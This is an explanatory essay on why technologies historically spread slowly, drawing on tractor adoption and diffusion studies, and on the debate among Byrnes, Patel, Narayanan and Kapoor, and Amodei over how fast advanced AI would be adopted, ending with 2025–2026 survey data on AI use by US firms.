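# Would advanced AI remove the human causes of slow technology adoption?

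## How slowly technologies have spread, and why

The diffusion of a technology is its spread from its first users to most of those who could benefit from it. Economists, sociologists and historians have studied diffusion since the middle of the twentieth century and agree that it is usually slow. The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg observed in 1972 that it was slow and that its speed varied widely from one invention to another. Hall (2004) judged in *Innovation and Diffusion* that three decades of further measurement supported his observations. The delay matters because an invention that few people use adds little to output or welfare. Whether artificial intelligence could shorten the delay depends on the causes, which differ from one stage of a technology's life to the next.

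### From invention to wide use

An invention is a method that works at least once, in its inventor's hands. A usable product is a version that other people can buy and rely on. First use happens when one actor deploys the technology, and wide use happens when most potential users have it. The adoption lag is the time between invention and use, and a figure for it means little unless readers know whether it refers to first use or wide use.

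The farm tractor took decades to go from invention to wide use. Economists who measure diffusion date its invention to 1892. Early tractors were heavy and suited mainly to ploughing and driving threshers. Farmers could not buy one versatile enough to cultivate between rows of growing crops, and so to replace their last horses, until the 1920s. Some farmers had used tractors for years by then, but in 1920 only about 4 percent of American farms had one. Manuelli and Seshadri, in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, follow the tractor's spread through American agriculture from 1910 to 1960, which puts wide use half a century or more after the invention. The possible gain was large all along. According to *Reshaping the Landscape*, a history of the tractor in American farming, draft animals consumed the output of roughly 22 percent of the cropland harvested between 1880 and 1920.

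The stages overlap, because users find faults and new uses that the makers then act on. Hall's example is hybrid corn, which the economist Zvi Griliches studied in 1957. Seed companies had to adapt the seed to each growing region, and farmers could not start using it until the companies had done so for their region. The older technology may also improve. Facing competition from steam in the nineteenth century, builders of sailing ships quickly raised their productivity, which slowed the change to steamships.

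*AI as Normal Technology* applies the same sequence to AI. Language models are the invention, a code editor built on them is a product, and diffusion follows as people adopt the product and adapt their work to it. The paper argues that each stage has its own speed limit, so fast invention does not by itself bring fast diffusion.

### The S-shaped curve

A plot of the share of potential users who have adopted a technology, year by year, usually has the shape of a stretched letter S. Adoption starts slowly, speeds up, and slows again as few non-users remain. The usual formula is the logistic curve:

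share = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(t − t0)))

Here t is the year, t0 is the year in which half of the potential users have adopted, and b sets the speed of adoption. Under this formula, all potential users eventually adopt. A more general version replaces the 1 in the numerator with a ceiling, which may be below 100 percent.

The time a technology takes to climb from 10 to 90 percent adoption can be calculated from the ratio of users to non-users. The formula makes this ratio equal to e^(b(t − t0)), so its natural logarithm rises by b every year. The ratio is 1/9 at 10 percent adoption and 9 at 90 percent, so its logarithm has to rise by ln 81, or about 4.4, which takes about 4.4/b years. Getting from 1 to 10 percent takes about 2.4/b years before that. As an illustration, a curve with b = 0.1 that passes through the tractor's 4 percent in 1920 reaches 10 percent in 1930, half of all farms in about 1952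 and 90 percent in 1974. The climb from 10 to 90 percent takes 44 years on this curve, and would take 22 if b were doubled.

Several processes produce this curve. Hall and Khan (2003), in *Adoption of New Technology*, describe the two leading explanations. In one, people learn of a technology from those who already use it, so it spreads like an infection. In the other, everyone knows about it but some gain more than others, and each adopts when the price falls below what the technology is worth to them. The shape of the curve cannot settle which explanation is right in a given case. The difference is important for AI because faster learning would steepen the curve under the first explanation but do little under the second, unless it also made the product cheaper or better.

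The curve also describes only how many have adopted a technology, not how much they use it. A company counts as an adopter whether one employee uses the technology or all of them do. *Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Mestieri, 2013) reports a test of the logistic curve on measures that include the amount of use, such as electricity produced or cars per person. The curve fitted badly in 53 percent of 3,921 technology-country pairs.

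### How long the lags have been

The most cited long-run estimate is that countries adopted technologies on average 45 years after their invention. It comes from *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010), which covered 15 technologies, including steamships, railways, telephones, electricity, cars and the internet, in 166 countries over two centuries.

Most of these cases have no record of who adopted when, so the two economists inferred the date of arrival from the amount of use. In their model, new versions of a technology keep arriving, and each adds less than the one before. Use therefore grows fast just after a technology reaches a country and later settles into a steady trend. In the equation they fitted, the logarithm of use in year t depends on national income, a straight-line trend and a term in ln(t − T), where T is the year of arrival. The slope of that last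 term is proportional to 1/(t − T), so it is ten times as steep five years after arrival as fifty years after. A country whose curve is still bending sharply must therefore have started using the technology recently. The lag is T minus the year of invention.

The draft of the paper (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) uses merchant steam- and motorships as an example, dating their invention to an American patent of 1788. It estimates that they arrived in the United States in 1813, Argentina in 1868, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959. Each estimate is the starting year that best explains the later bend in the country's tonnage figures, not the year a steamship first docked there. The fit is poor for Japan because the Second World War destroyed most of its fleet.

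Comin and Hobijn also discarded about a third of their 1,278 technology-country pairs, mostly because the method's estimate put adoption more than ten years before the invention. Adoption lags in the remaining pairs vary widely, with a mean of 47 years, a median of 35 and a standard deviation of 39 in the draft. Differences between technologies account for 54 percent of the variation and differences between countries for 18 percent.

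The 45-year figure is the average time a technology takes to arrive in a country, across rich and poor countries. It overstates the wait for first use in the leading economies, since the United States and Britain adopted much faster than the rest. Because technologies spread within a country only after they arrive, the figure also understates how long wide use takes.

Comin and Hobijn found that a technology invented ten years after another reached countries 4.3 years faster on average. They found a similar pattern before and after 1950, so computers and post-war trade cannot fully explain it. In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (2026), Fink, Menéndez and Raffo extended this work to 31 technologies in 139 countries and found a mean lag of 41 years and a median of 36. The table shows some of their average lags and the event from which each is measured.

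| Technology | Event that starts the clock | What the data count | Mean lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam- and motorships | First US steamboat patent, 1788 | Tonnage | 119 |
| Cars | Daimler's first motor vehicle, 1885 | Cars in use | 39 |
| Solar power | Silicon cell at Bell Labs, 1954 | Electricity generated | 56 |
| Electric cars | General Motors prototype, 1973 | Cars in use | 37 |
| 3G mobile networks | Public launch in Japan, 2001 | People within coverage | 7 |
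| 4G mobile networks | Commercial launch in Norway, 2009 | People within coverage | 2 |

Mobile networks appear to have spread so fast partly because of how their spread is measured. The count for solar power starts with a laboratory device, while the count for 4G starts with a finished commercial service and includes people who live within reach of a signal but don't use it. Adoption has still sped up after allowing for this. On measures of actual use, personal computers took 14 years on average and the internet took 6. But solar power, invented after the Second World War, took longer than cars.

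Some arrival dates in the same study probably reflect when the statistics begin rather than when the technology arrived. The tractor's lag averages 65 years, but the median country and the slowest countries all have a lag of 69, which means arrival in 1961. Fertilizer arrival dates also cluster in 1961, and dozens of countries are unlikely to have received both technologies in the same year.

### What causes the delay

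Hall and Khan point out that a potential user is usually choosing between adopting now and adopting later, rather than between adopting and never adopting. The benefits arrive over many years, while much of the cost comes at the start and cannot be recovered. Much of that cost is complementary investment, meaning the equipment, software, training and redesigned work that a technology needs before it yields benefits. Economists' explanations for delay fall into three groups, according to what the user is waiting for.

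Social lag is delay from people's learning, habits, bargaining or consent, where no formal rule imposes it:

- People may not know that a technology exists or pays until they see others use it.
- Workers may need skills that take long to acquire.
- Firms may have to reorganise their work first, as factories did when they changed from steam to electric power.
- Managers who cannot recover the cost of a mistake have reason to wait for better information, even when the expected benefit already exceeds the cost.
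- Suppliers hesitate to invest without committed customers; in a 1995 study of American car-parts makers by Susan Helper, firms that stood to gain much from computer-controlled machine tools but lacked a stable customer base adopted them in fewer than half of cases.
- A telephone or a payment network is worth little to one user until many others have joined.
- A new practice may clash with local norms or with the way people already work.

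Institutional lag is delay from formal rules and from bodies whose permission or decision is required:

- Regulators and standards bodies may have to act before anyone can sell or use the product.
- Investors hold back where the law does not protect what they build.
- Producers of the older technology may persuade legislators to obstruct the new one.

Comin and Mestieri describe a test of whether lobbying by producers of older technologies slows the adoption of new ones, using data on 20 technologies in 23 advanced economies. These producers have the most reason to lobby when the new technology is only somewhat better than theirs, because barriers to it can then stop their customers from switching. If lobbying matters, political systems that make it harder should speed up the adoption of such technologies in particular, and the data showed this pattern. The test covers only one theory and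 only rich countries, so how much delay lobbying explains elsewhere remains open.

Physical lag is delay from the time that construction, manufacture, transport, experiments and living things take:

- Cars needed roads, filling stations and repair shops.
- An idea may be ahead of what the makers of machinery can build.
- Adapting a technology to local conditions can require trials, and a seed breeder has to wait for the plants to grow.

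Some technologies spread slowly because adopting them is not yet profitable, which is not delay in any of these senses. Manuelli and Seshadri attribute the tractor's spread to gradual improvements in its quality and to rising farm wages. Weak demand also slows adoption. Comin and Mestieri cite numerically controlled turning machines in Britain, which only 7 percent of potential users had adopted after eight years. A diffusion curve that ignored the economy's poor performance in that period predicted over 30 percent, while one that allowed for it predicted 13 percent.

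Most real delays have causes from more than one group. A farmer who wanted a tractor in 1925 had to learn to drive and repair it, might have needed a bank loan, and depended on a dealer for fuel and spare parts. Even if the farmer had learned in an afternoon, the bank and the dealer would have taken just as long.

### Which causes depend on people

Here, advanced AI means AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do, at a competitive cost. In an AI-run firm, AI systems do the management and most or all of the cognitive work. In every case that Comin and Hobijn measured, people did the learning, deciding and organising, so the historical record cannot directly show how long adoption takes when people don't do this work. The claim in Narayanan's slides that "Adoption happens at human speed" is hard to dispute as a description of the past.

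Some of these causes are human-bound, meaning that they depend on how fast people learn, decide or coordinate. Social, institutional and physical delays each include some causes that are human-bound and some that are not. An AI system that already has a skill removes the wait for training, but it doesn't replace a customer who distrusts the product. AI could help a regulator's staff read an application faster, but a waiting period fixed by statute would still run its full length. Engineers and planners spend months on a road before anyone pours the concrete, which then takes its own time to set. People who expect advanced AI to spread like skilled labour and people who expect it to spread like electricity disagree mainly about how much of the past delay was human-bound.

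## Two forecasts: AI as skilled labour and AI as normal technology

Forecasts of how fast advanced AI would spread depend heavily on the precedent the forecaster chooses. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue from electricity and similar technologies. Electricity suggests a timescale of decades, because factory owners took that long to rebuild their plants around electric motors. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel instead compare AI to a skilled worker looking for a job, which suggests weeks or months. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, expects AI to spread faster than any previous technology, though still with delays of years.

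### The argument from skilled labour

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) quotes Byrnes's argument that highly skilled, experienced and enterprising immigrants manage to join an economy immediately and that, however they do it, artificial general intelligence (AGI) will be able to do the same.

AGI has many meanings, and the argument depends on a demanding one. In *Four ways Econ makes people dumber re: future AI*, Byrnes (2025) uses it for a combination of chips, algorithms, electricity and perhaps remotely operated robots that can do on its own what ambitious adults do. It could found and run companies, carry out research, learn new skills and operate an unfamiliar robot after very little practice. An AI could be advanced with less initiative and physical skill than this. Byrnes wrote in August 2025 that no such system existed yet.

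The argument runs as follows:

1. Earlier technologies spread slowly largely because people had to learn to use them and then decide to use them.
2. A skilled immigrant does not have to wait for other people to do this. The newcomer finds out where the work is, learns the job and, if nobody is hiring, starts a business.
3. AGI could do all of these things.
4. Employers would find AGI easier to take on than a person.
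5. Therefore AGI would enter the economy about as fast as people find jobs and found firms, or faster.

Byrnes thinks economists resist this conclusion because of the words "labour" and "capital". Because AI is a machine, they class it as capital and expect it to make human workers more productive, as machines have so far. Replacing a worker with a machine takes only the employer's decision, whereas a machine that helps a worker is useful only once the worker has learned to operate it. In the discussion under *Four ways learning Econ makes people dumber re: future AI*, a professor of economics agreed that colleagues tend to assume AI will always be a tool that people use. Another reader objected that economics already has the idea of human capital, which fits AI better than either word.

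Patel argues that AI workers would be easier to hire and train than people. A new employee can take months to learn how a firm works, while an AI could read all of the firm's internal messages and shared files in minutes and take on the skills of the AI workers already there. Hiring people is also risky, and Patel compares it to a "lemons market", in which buyers cannot tell good products from bad ones before they pay. An employer who has tested one copy of a model can start another without taking that risk again. Firms constantly hire people despite these problems, and knowledge workers together earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so Patel expects that firms would buy AI labour on a very large scale.

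A firm that copies a model it already uses knows what it is getting, but a model that has done well in accounts may still do badly in purchasing. The copies also share the same faults, so one unnoticed error can occur in every department at once. A careful employer might therefore test the first copy for longer than it would test a human recruit, and then add thousands more in a day.

The comparison also fails for an AI that cannot learn on the job. Patel describes a dinner at which someone asked a biologist what AI would struggle with. The biologist gave the example of deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that training a model for it would be easy. Patel thought the researcher, like many forecasters, had overlooked that each laboratory prepares its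 slides differently and that a day's work contains a hundred small judgements of this sort, so training a separate model for each would not be worthwhile. Human workers learn to make these judgements from experience and colleagues' remarks. If AI cannot, people have to adapt it to every workplace, which brings back much of the work that slowed earlier technologies. Patel used this point to argue that the models of 2025 were not yet comparable to workers.

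The premise about immigrants is weaker than the one about hiring. It describes the most employable immigrants, and even they may have to wait. A surgeon who moves abroad, for example, usually needs a new licence before operating. And a labour market that can find a place for one engineer in a month could not do so for a hundred million, because they would need equipment, customers and somebody to coordinate them.

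Byrnes answers a similar objection by comparing the arrival of AGIs to ordinary population growth. When a population grows, demand for nearly every product rises along with production, and unit costs fall as producers gain experience. Byrnes argues that the same would happen if the new inhabitants were AGIs, which could spend money on ambitious projects such as curing cancer. This is a good reason to think that the work would not run out. The comparison is less informative about speed, because human populations have grown by a few percent a year at most, which has given equipment time to keep up.

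### The argument from earlier technologies

Narayanan and Kapoor set out the normal technology view in an essay in April 2025 and restated it that September. They compare AI with earlier general-purpose technologies, meaning those with uses in most parts of the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, reduce the thesis to a chain of causes between a new AI capability and its effect on society. As premises and a conclusion, it reads:

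1. AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when a laboratory develops it.
2. A new capability passes through four stages before it has wide effects, and each stage has a speed limit.
3. Many of these limits lie outside the AI system, in its users, in organisations and in the law.
4. Improving the system's technical design does not remove limits that lie outside it.
5. Therefore AI's effects will arrive gradually, even if its capabilities improve fast.

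The table shows an example of each stage, taken from Narayanan's slides on the argument, and the main limits that the two researchers and their discussion partners describe.

| Stage | Example | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|
| Methods and capabilities | Large language models | Developers need feedback from real use |
| Products and applications | A code editor with AI built in | Products need testing in real conditions, where failures have a cost |
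| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Users have to learn, and habits change slowly |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Organisations and laws have to change, often through collective action |

The limit on capabilities is the most contested. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, an outside analysis of the essay, points out that this limit implies each advance in AI would have to wait until people had widely deployed the one before, so AI development would move at the pace of adoption. It also offers a possible reply. Developers can improve some abilities, such as programming, mostly in the laboratory, and a system extremely good at these might acquire general skills that carried over to other work with little further feedback.

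Narayanan and Kapoor's case for slow adaptation does not depend on that dispute. They point to air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although the drawbacks of not modernising it have become plain. They also report repeatedly finding that AI speeds up parts of a job that were not the bottleneck. Earlier software has already delivered many of the available gains, and regulation or some other outside constraint often slows the remaining parts. They add that in legal services and scientific research, competition can absorb the gains, because each side uses AI to do more and neither ends up ahead. That last point concerns how much good AI does rather than how fast it spreads, since both sides in a lawsuit may have adopted it completely.

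Much of the support for this argument comes from history. During the internet boom of the late 1990s, many people announced a new economy in which the old rules no longer applied. Economists who had studied steam, electricity and personal computers replied that such technologies take decades to have a large effect. The blog post *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow*, from Overcoming Bias, argues that those economists were basically right and predicts that AI will follow the same course. But in these cases too, people did all the work of adopting the technology.

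The argument is most open to attack where it infers that an AI system can't affect obstacles that lie outside it. A user's learning curve lies outside the AI, but it disappears if the AI does the user's job. A firm's outdated procedures also lie outside it, but a new competitor doesn't have to follow them. Air traffic control is a harder case for Byrnes and Patel. Skilled engineers have been available for as long as the equipment has been out of date, and their skill has not been enough to replace it. AI that spreads like skilled labour would face the same obstacles.

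Narayanan and Kapoor call their view "as much a prescription as a prediction", and they write that many limits on AI's power are, and should be, external. They would therefore like institutions to preserve part of the delay they expect. How long that part lasts would depend on whether governments and firms, including those that gain from moving first, agree with them.

They also insist that news about AI capabilities should not change anyone's mind about the thesis. Disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 brought them new readers, which they found strange because they had never predicted that capabilities would stop improving. By the same reasoning, a breakthrough would not count against them. The thesis has to be tested by what happens after a capability exists. They plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that compares AI agents, into a warning system for capabilities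 that could transform particular fields. Once AI has such a capability, they say, their claims about non-technical barriers will face a much harder test.

### Amodei's middle position

In February 2026 Patel put the hiring argument to Amodei in the interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Amodei replied that diffusion is real and does not come only from the limitations of AI models. There is one fast exponential curve for what the models can do, in Amodei's account, and another for their spread through the economy, which follows behind. AI will spread much faster than previous technologies have, "but not infinitely fast". The reasoning has four steps:

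1. Buyers adopt a very useful product faster, because they shorten their usual procedures to get it.
2. They still do not skip every step, and some steps take months.
3. Even AI at the level of the best human experts would not be useful enough to make them skip everything.
4. Therefore AI will spread faster than any earlier technology, with a delay that remains noticeable.

Amodei's main evidence is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Individual enthusiasts and start-ups adopt such products many months before a large food company does, even though Claude Code is easy to set up and developers at large companies have no technical reason to start later. The company's lawyers have to approve the product, its security and compliance staff have to check it, and somebody has to give every employee access. Executives who do not follow AI closely have to decide that it is worth, say, $50 million,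 and then explain it to the managers two levels below, who plan how to introduce it to 3,000 developers. Some large customers have shortened their purchasing procedures because they found Claude Code so productive.

Some of this delay occurs because Claude Code is a tool that people have to direct. Amodei mentions old software that checks code before release and has to be rewritten to work with the new system. The model can rewrite it, but someone has to tell it to. A capable employee or AGI in Byrnes's sense would notice the problem and propose a solution. But the budget and the security review would still take time as long as people make those decisions.

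Amodei forecast a "country of geniuses in a data center", meaning very many AI systems, each at the level of a Nobel Prize winner. He gave it a 90 percent chance of arriving within ten years and had a hunch, at roughly even odds, that it would take one to three. Trillions of dollars in revenue might follow after a delay of a year or two. Amodei thought the delay could stretch to five years but doubted it would.

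Anthropic has to act on this guess, because data centres take a year or two to build or reserve. Amodei said that if it ordered $1 trillion a year of computing power for the end of 2027 and its revenue then reached only $800 billion, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. Revenue takes two years to rise from $10 billion to $1 trillion if it grows tenfold a year, about 2.9 years at fivefold growth, and about 4.2 years at threefold growth. Amodei thinks powerful AI might support growth anywhere in this range. He sells AI, so he has an interest in making adoption sound fast, but his company would be ruined if it bought computing power based on an exaggerated forecast.

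The estimate of one to five years is not directly comparable with the historical lags, because it measures revenue rather than how widely a technology is used. A few rich industries could pay trillions while most potential users still had nothing. Amodei expects longer waits where a product has to reach everyone. Covid vaccines took about a year and a half to distribute, and health workers are still trying to eliminate polio decades after the invention of a vaccine. A cure designed by AI would also need to be manufactured and approved by regulators. Amodei regards polio as the most difficult case and expects most of the economy to move faster.

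### What the two camps have said to each other

The debate became more direct after April 2025, when the normal technology essay came out within two weeks of *AI 2027*. That scenario describes superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, arriving rapidly. Scott Alexander, a blogger who co-wrote it, wrote a long reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. By their account, he considers recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, a central point of disagreement and was surprised that their essay barely mentioned it. They answered in the guide that self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence, because better technical design cannot overcome the external obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI. In a footnote, they conceded that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

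Alexander also disputed Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Alexander argued that evolution on the savanna did not select for forecasting skill, so there is no reason to think that humans have reached the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that human ability is not fixed by biology, since people improve by using better tools, including AI. A well-trained team with simple software may already be close to the best accuracy possible. This exchange matters for control and safety but less for adoption, because an AI that does an office worker's job equally well for less money can replace that worker even if it forecasts no better than the best people.

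Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, and Narayanan discussed delay more directly in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*. Cotra began with products such as self-driving cars and travel-booking agents, which have to encounter failures in the real world to learn from them. This slows development because developers have to wait for the data, and people may not want to be test subjects while the product still makes mistakes. Cotra then asked whether AI could escape this limit by training in simulations, or by becoming so good at learning that it needed little practice in each new field. Narayanan maintained that adoption would stay gradual, especially where mistakes have serious consequences. Even if AI could learn in the ways Cotra suggested, this would mainly speed up development, and a hospital that received a finished product sooner would still have to decide whether to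 trust it.

The two camps published a joint statement in November 2025, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). Three of the colleagues also co-wrote *AI 2027*. They expect AI to transform the world radically within a decade, and progress to accelerate sharply around the time that AI automates AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual economic growth of the kind that earlier innovations brought.

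Both sides made concessions about what they call strong AGI. The *AI 2027* team accepted that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if developers built and deployed it in the near future. Their concession covers strong AGI that is already in use, and they argue that putting AI to use takes a long time. So although they appear to concede the labour argument, which is about AI of that strength, they can still hold that the need for permission, trust and reorganised institutions would delay the deployment of strong AGI for years. The concession does mean that they can no longer cite the history of electricity as if it applied unchanged to every kind of AI.

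### Where they still disagree

The two forecasts still differ on whether advanced AI would be a tool that people adopt or a worker that adapts itself. In *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner lists this question among three open technical disputes behind AI policy (Toner, 2025). Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and organisations to keep control. Their essay predicts that controlling AI will make up a growing share of people's work, according to the critical reply *AI is Not Normal Technology*. If so, much of the work of adoption would still move at a human pace, because supervisors have to understand a system before they can oversee it. Byrnes and Patel imagine a system that needs no more supervision than a good colleague, and perhaps one that runs the firm.

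Employers could make different choices for different kinds of work. A hospital could let AI run its bookkeeping as an employee would, but treat it as a tool in surgery, where a doctor is responsible for the result. The labour argument would then hold in some occupations long before others, and the average speed of diffusion would depend on each group's share of the economy.

The camps also disagree about whether AI capable enough for the labour argument to apply is coming soon. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea of a sudden leap in capability and regard superintelligence as incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. They do not claim to know what will follow the advanced AI their essay describes, and they compare planning for it now to trying to predict electricity or computers at the start of the Industrial Revolution. A reader of Byrnes's post suggested that the whole disagreement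 is about whether superintelligence is plausible within about a decade. Byrnes disagreed, noting that people discuss the effects of climate change in 2050 and 2100, and argued that anyone who really expected superintelligence within fifty years would already treat it as one of the most important facts about the future.

Byrnes's reply separates the question of when advanced AI will arrive from the question of how long it would then take to spread, which the debate often conflates. The arrival date doesn't directly affect the speed of adoption. Someone could expect advanced AI in 2060 and still think that firms would adopt it within months. Narayanan and Kapoor argue mostly about AI within the period they think they can foresee, so their case is weakest on how quickly a much stronger system would spread.

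Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that prominent disputes of this kind are more philosophical disagreements about the history and future of technological change than factual ones about the technology. That fits the question of whether electricity or the immigrant is the better precedent, which no measurement of a model's abilities can settle. But some of the disagreement is about things people can observe. An employer can put an AI system into an unfamiliar office and see whether it learns the work without anyone training it, and investors can see how long an AI-run firm takes to win its first customers.

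## What the spread of AI so far shows

A firm may go without AI because something delays it or because the product is not yet worth having. Suppose an AI service costs $30 a month per employee and saves $100 worth of work. Setting it up, training staff and getting approval would cost another $90 a month, so the firm declines. Economists call these additional costs frictions. The firm would accept if a better model raised the saving to $150, or if easier set-up cut the $90 to $50. A count of the firms that use AI does not show whether friction or poor quality keeps the others away, so the count alone supports neither forecast.

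### The tractor without friction

Historians and economists long treated the tractor as an example of friction slowing adoption. After adjusting for inflation, the average tractor cost about the same in the 1920s as in the 1940s and 1950s, yet farmers bought far more tractors in the later decades. Manuelli and Seshadri quote Sally Clarke's estimate that for every corn belt farmer who owned a tractor in 1929, another should have bought one but had not. Scarce credit and uncertain crop prices explained only part of the gap.

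Manuelli and Seshadri built a model with none of these obstacles. Its farmers can rent any machine, animal or field for a year, so nobody has to save up for a tractor or regret buying one. Each year they choose the most profitable mix at that year's prices. The two economists fed in the actual prices, wages, interest rates and running costs from 1910 to 1960, and compared the number of tractors in the model with the number on American farms. The model reproduced the slow start and the later surge. Two changes account for most of this:

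- Tractors improved. From the prices, sales and features of almost every model sold between 1919 and 1955, the economists estimated that average quality more than doubled. Sticker prices hid this, because a better machine at the same price looks like no change at all.
- Labour became expensive. Farm wages were flat until about 1930, halved by 1934 and then doubled between 1940 and 1950. Working with horses took more labour, so higher wages hurt the old technology more than the new one.

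If either wages or tractor quality is held at its 1910 level, the model's farmers adopt tractors too slowly. The model has about 30 percent too few tractors in the late 1950s when wages are fixed, and far too few in every decade when quality is fixed.

The study shows that a fifty-year diffusion curve can arise even if farmers never hesitate, but it does not prove that friction was absent. The economists set the model's parameters to match the numbers of tractors and horses, relative to farm output, in 1910 and 1960, so only the path between those years tests the model. They averaged prices over five years, and they acknowledge that this partly stands in for the adjustment costs they left out. They also took the slow improvement of the tractor as given, so any friction that held back its makers lies outside the model.

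Gross's *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology* shows that tractors spread rapidly through the few jobs that early models could do, and spread to other jobs only after engineers had made a more general machine. Treating the chatbot of 2023 and the AI agent of 2026 as one product, and concluding that firms took years to adopt it, is the same mistake as treating a 1910 tractor as equal to a 1960 tractor.

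### Is slow diffusion an excuse?

In December 2025 Patel argued that AI had little effect outside programming because the models lacked abilities that firms need, such as learning on the job. Patel called blaming slow diffusion "cope", slang for a comforting excuse. As evidence, Patel cited the laboratories' revenue, which was about one ten-thousandth of the trillions of dollars a year that firms would pay for AI able to do knowledge work.

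The figure is imprecise. Patel has put the world's wages at more than $50 trillion a year, and a ten-thousandth of $50 trillion is $5 billion, but Anthropic's revenue alone was running at $9 billion to $10 billion a year by the end of 2025. A larger problem is that revenue depends on price as well as quantity. If competing labs sold AI work at a hundredth of the human wage, AI could do a lot of work and bring in little revenue. Low revenue also doesn't show why customers buy so little, which was the point in dispute.

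Amodei replied with the example of Claude Code, which large companies adopt months later than start-ups do. Every customer was looking at the same product, so this delay supports the friction explanation better than low revenue supports the claim that AI lacks the necessary abilities. It isn't conclusive, since a food distributor with a few programmers may also gain less from a programming agent than a start-up that only writes software.

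In the interview with Patel, Amodei also pointed to Anthropic's revenue growth. Revenue went from nothing to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to $9 billion or $10 billion in 2025, and the company added a few billion more in January 2026. Whatever friction exists did not prevent this growth. But a supplier can grow partly by taking business from its rivals. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that the share of firms paying OpenAI levelled off after rising for most of 2025, while the share paying Anthropic began rising much faster in early 2026 and overtook OpenAI's.

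Amodei and Patel disagreed less than the word "cope" suggests. Amodei said that AI was not yet essentially AGI and that everyone in the room would know if it were. Patel accepted that a country of geniuses would face a slight slowdown. So both thought that AI's lack of ability explained much of the shortfall at the time, but they differed over how much delay would remain once AI had that ability.

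Earlier in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In November, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) forecast it by 2030, largely because AI had become so good at mathematics, solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours, and because much AI research consists of similarly well-defined problems. Eleven days later, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) repeated that the models' weak learning limits their usefulness and that they remain worse than people at almost everything. In Patel's example, GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but cannot do the job of Patel's video editor.

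So the claim about "cope" survives the new forecast and can now be tested sooner. If AI learns on the job by 2030 and firms then take ten years to employ it, Patel will have been wrong about friction. The test requires a measure of AI's ability that doesn't depend on sales. Patel's December essay came close to ruling this out by treating the absence of trillions in revenue as proof that earlier definitions of AGI had been too narrow. If low ability is defined by low revenue, low revenue can't also be evidence that low ability is the cause of weak sales.

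### How many firms and workers use AI

Estimates of AI use in the United States vary widely because surveys measure different things. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026) compares three surveys from late 2025. About 18 percent of firms used AI, 41 percent of workers used generative AI for their jobs, and 78 percent of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI in some form. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95 percent of all firms but employ only 27 percent of workers. The share of firms using AI therefore mostly reflects small businesses, while the other two measures give more weight to large ones.

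The count of firms using AI comes from the Census Bureau, which surveys a sample of 1.2 million businesses in rotation, asking each one every twelve weeks whether it has used AI in the past two weeks. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports a response rate of about 10 percent for the months in which the Bureau added detailed questions on AI. When the question first appeared in September 2023, 3.7 percent of firms said yes, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026). By late 2025 the share had reached about 10 percent. In November 2025 the Bureau stopped asking about AI in "producing goods or services" and began asking about any business function. The broader wording alone raised the figure to about 18 percent.

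Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* charts the Bureau's figures on the new question, which show AI use rising steadily from 17.3 percent of firms in November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026. On the logistic curve described earlier, that rise implies a speed b of about 0.5. At that speed, use would climb from 10 to 90 percent of firms in roughly nine years, reaching 90 percent by 2033. Manuelli and Seshadri cite a study of 265 innovations in which the same climb usually took 15 to 30 years. The projection rests on less than a year of data, assumes that every firm eventually adopts AI, and includes firms that use it only once every two weeks for a task such as writing advertisements.

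Short-term changes in this series have misled people before. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, recalls a chart from September 2025 that seemed to show AI use falling among large companies. A year later, 40.7 percent of firms with at least 250 employees reported using AI, up from around 30 percent in February. Since 19 October 2026, an executive order has required the Bureau to ask firms about "Super Intelligence" instead of AI, which may cause another break in the series.

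Two other sources give higher figures. The Ramp AI Index (described on the FRED Blog) infers adoption from the card and invoice spending of businesses that use the payments company Ramp. These firms are not a random sample, and the index misses free tools and AI built into other software. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia.

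| Source | What it counts | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kent Applied, from Census data | US firms using AI in any function in the past two weeks | September to October 2026 | 24.6% |
| Bonney and colleagues | The same, weighted by number of employees | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% |
| FRED Blog, from Ramp data | Firms paying for an AI product | September 2026 | More than half |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Firms using AI, by executives' account, in four countries | Published in 2026 | 69% |
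| Allen | US workers using generative AI for their jobs | November 2025 | 41% |
| Allen | US workers using it every day for their jobs | November 2025 | 12% |

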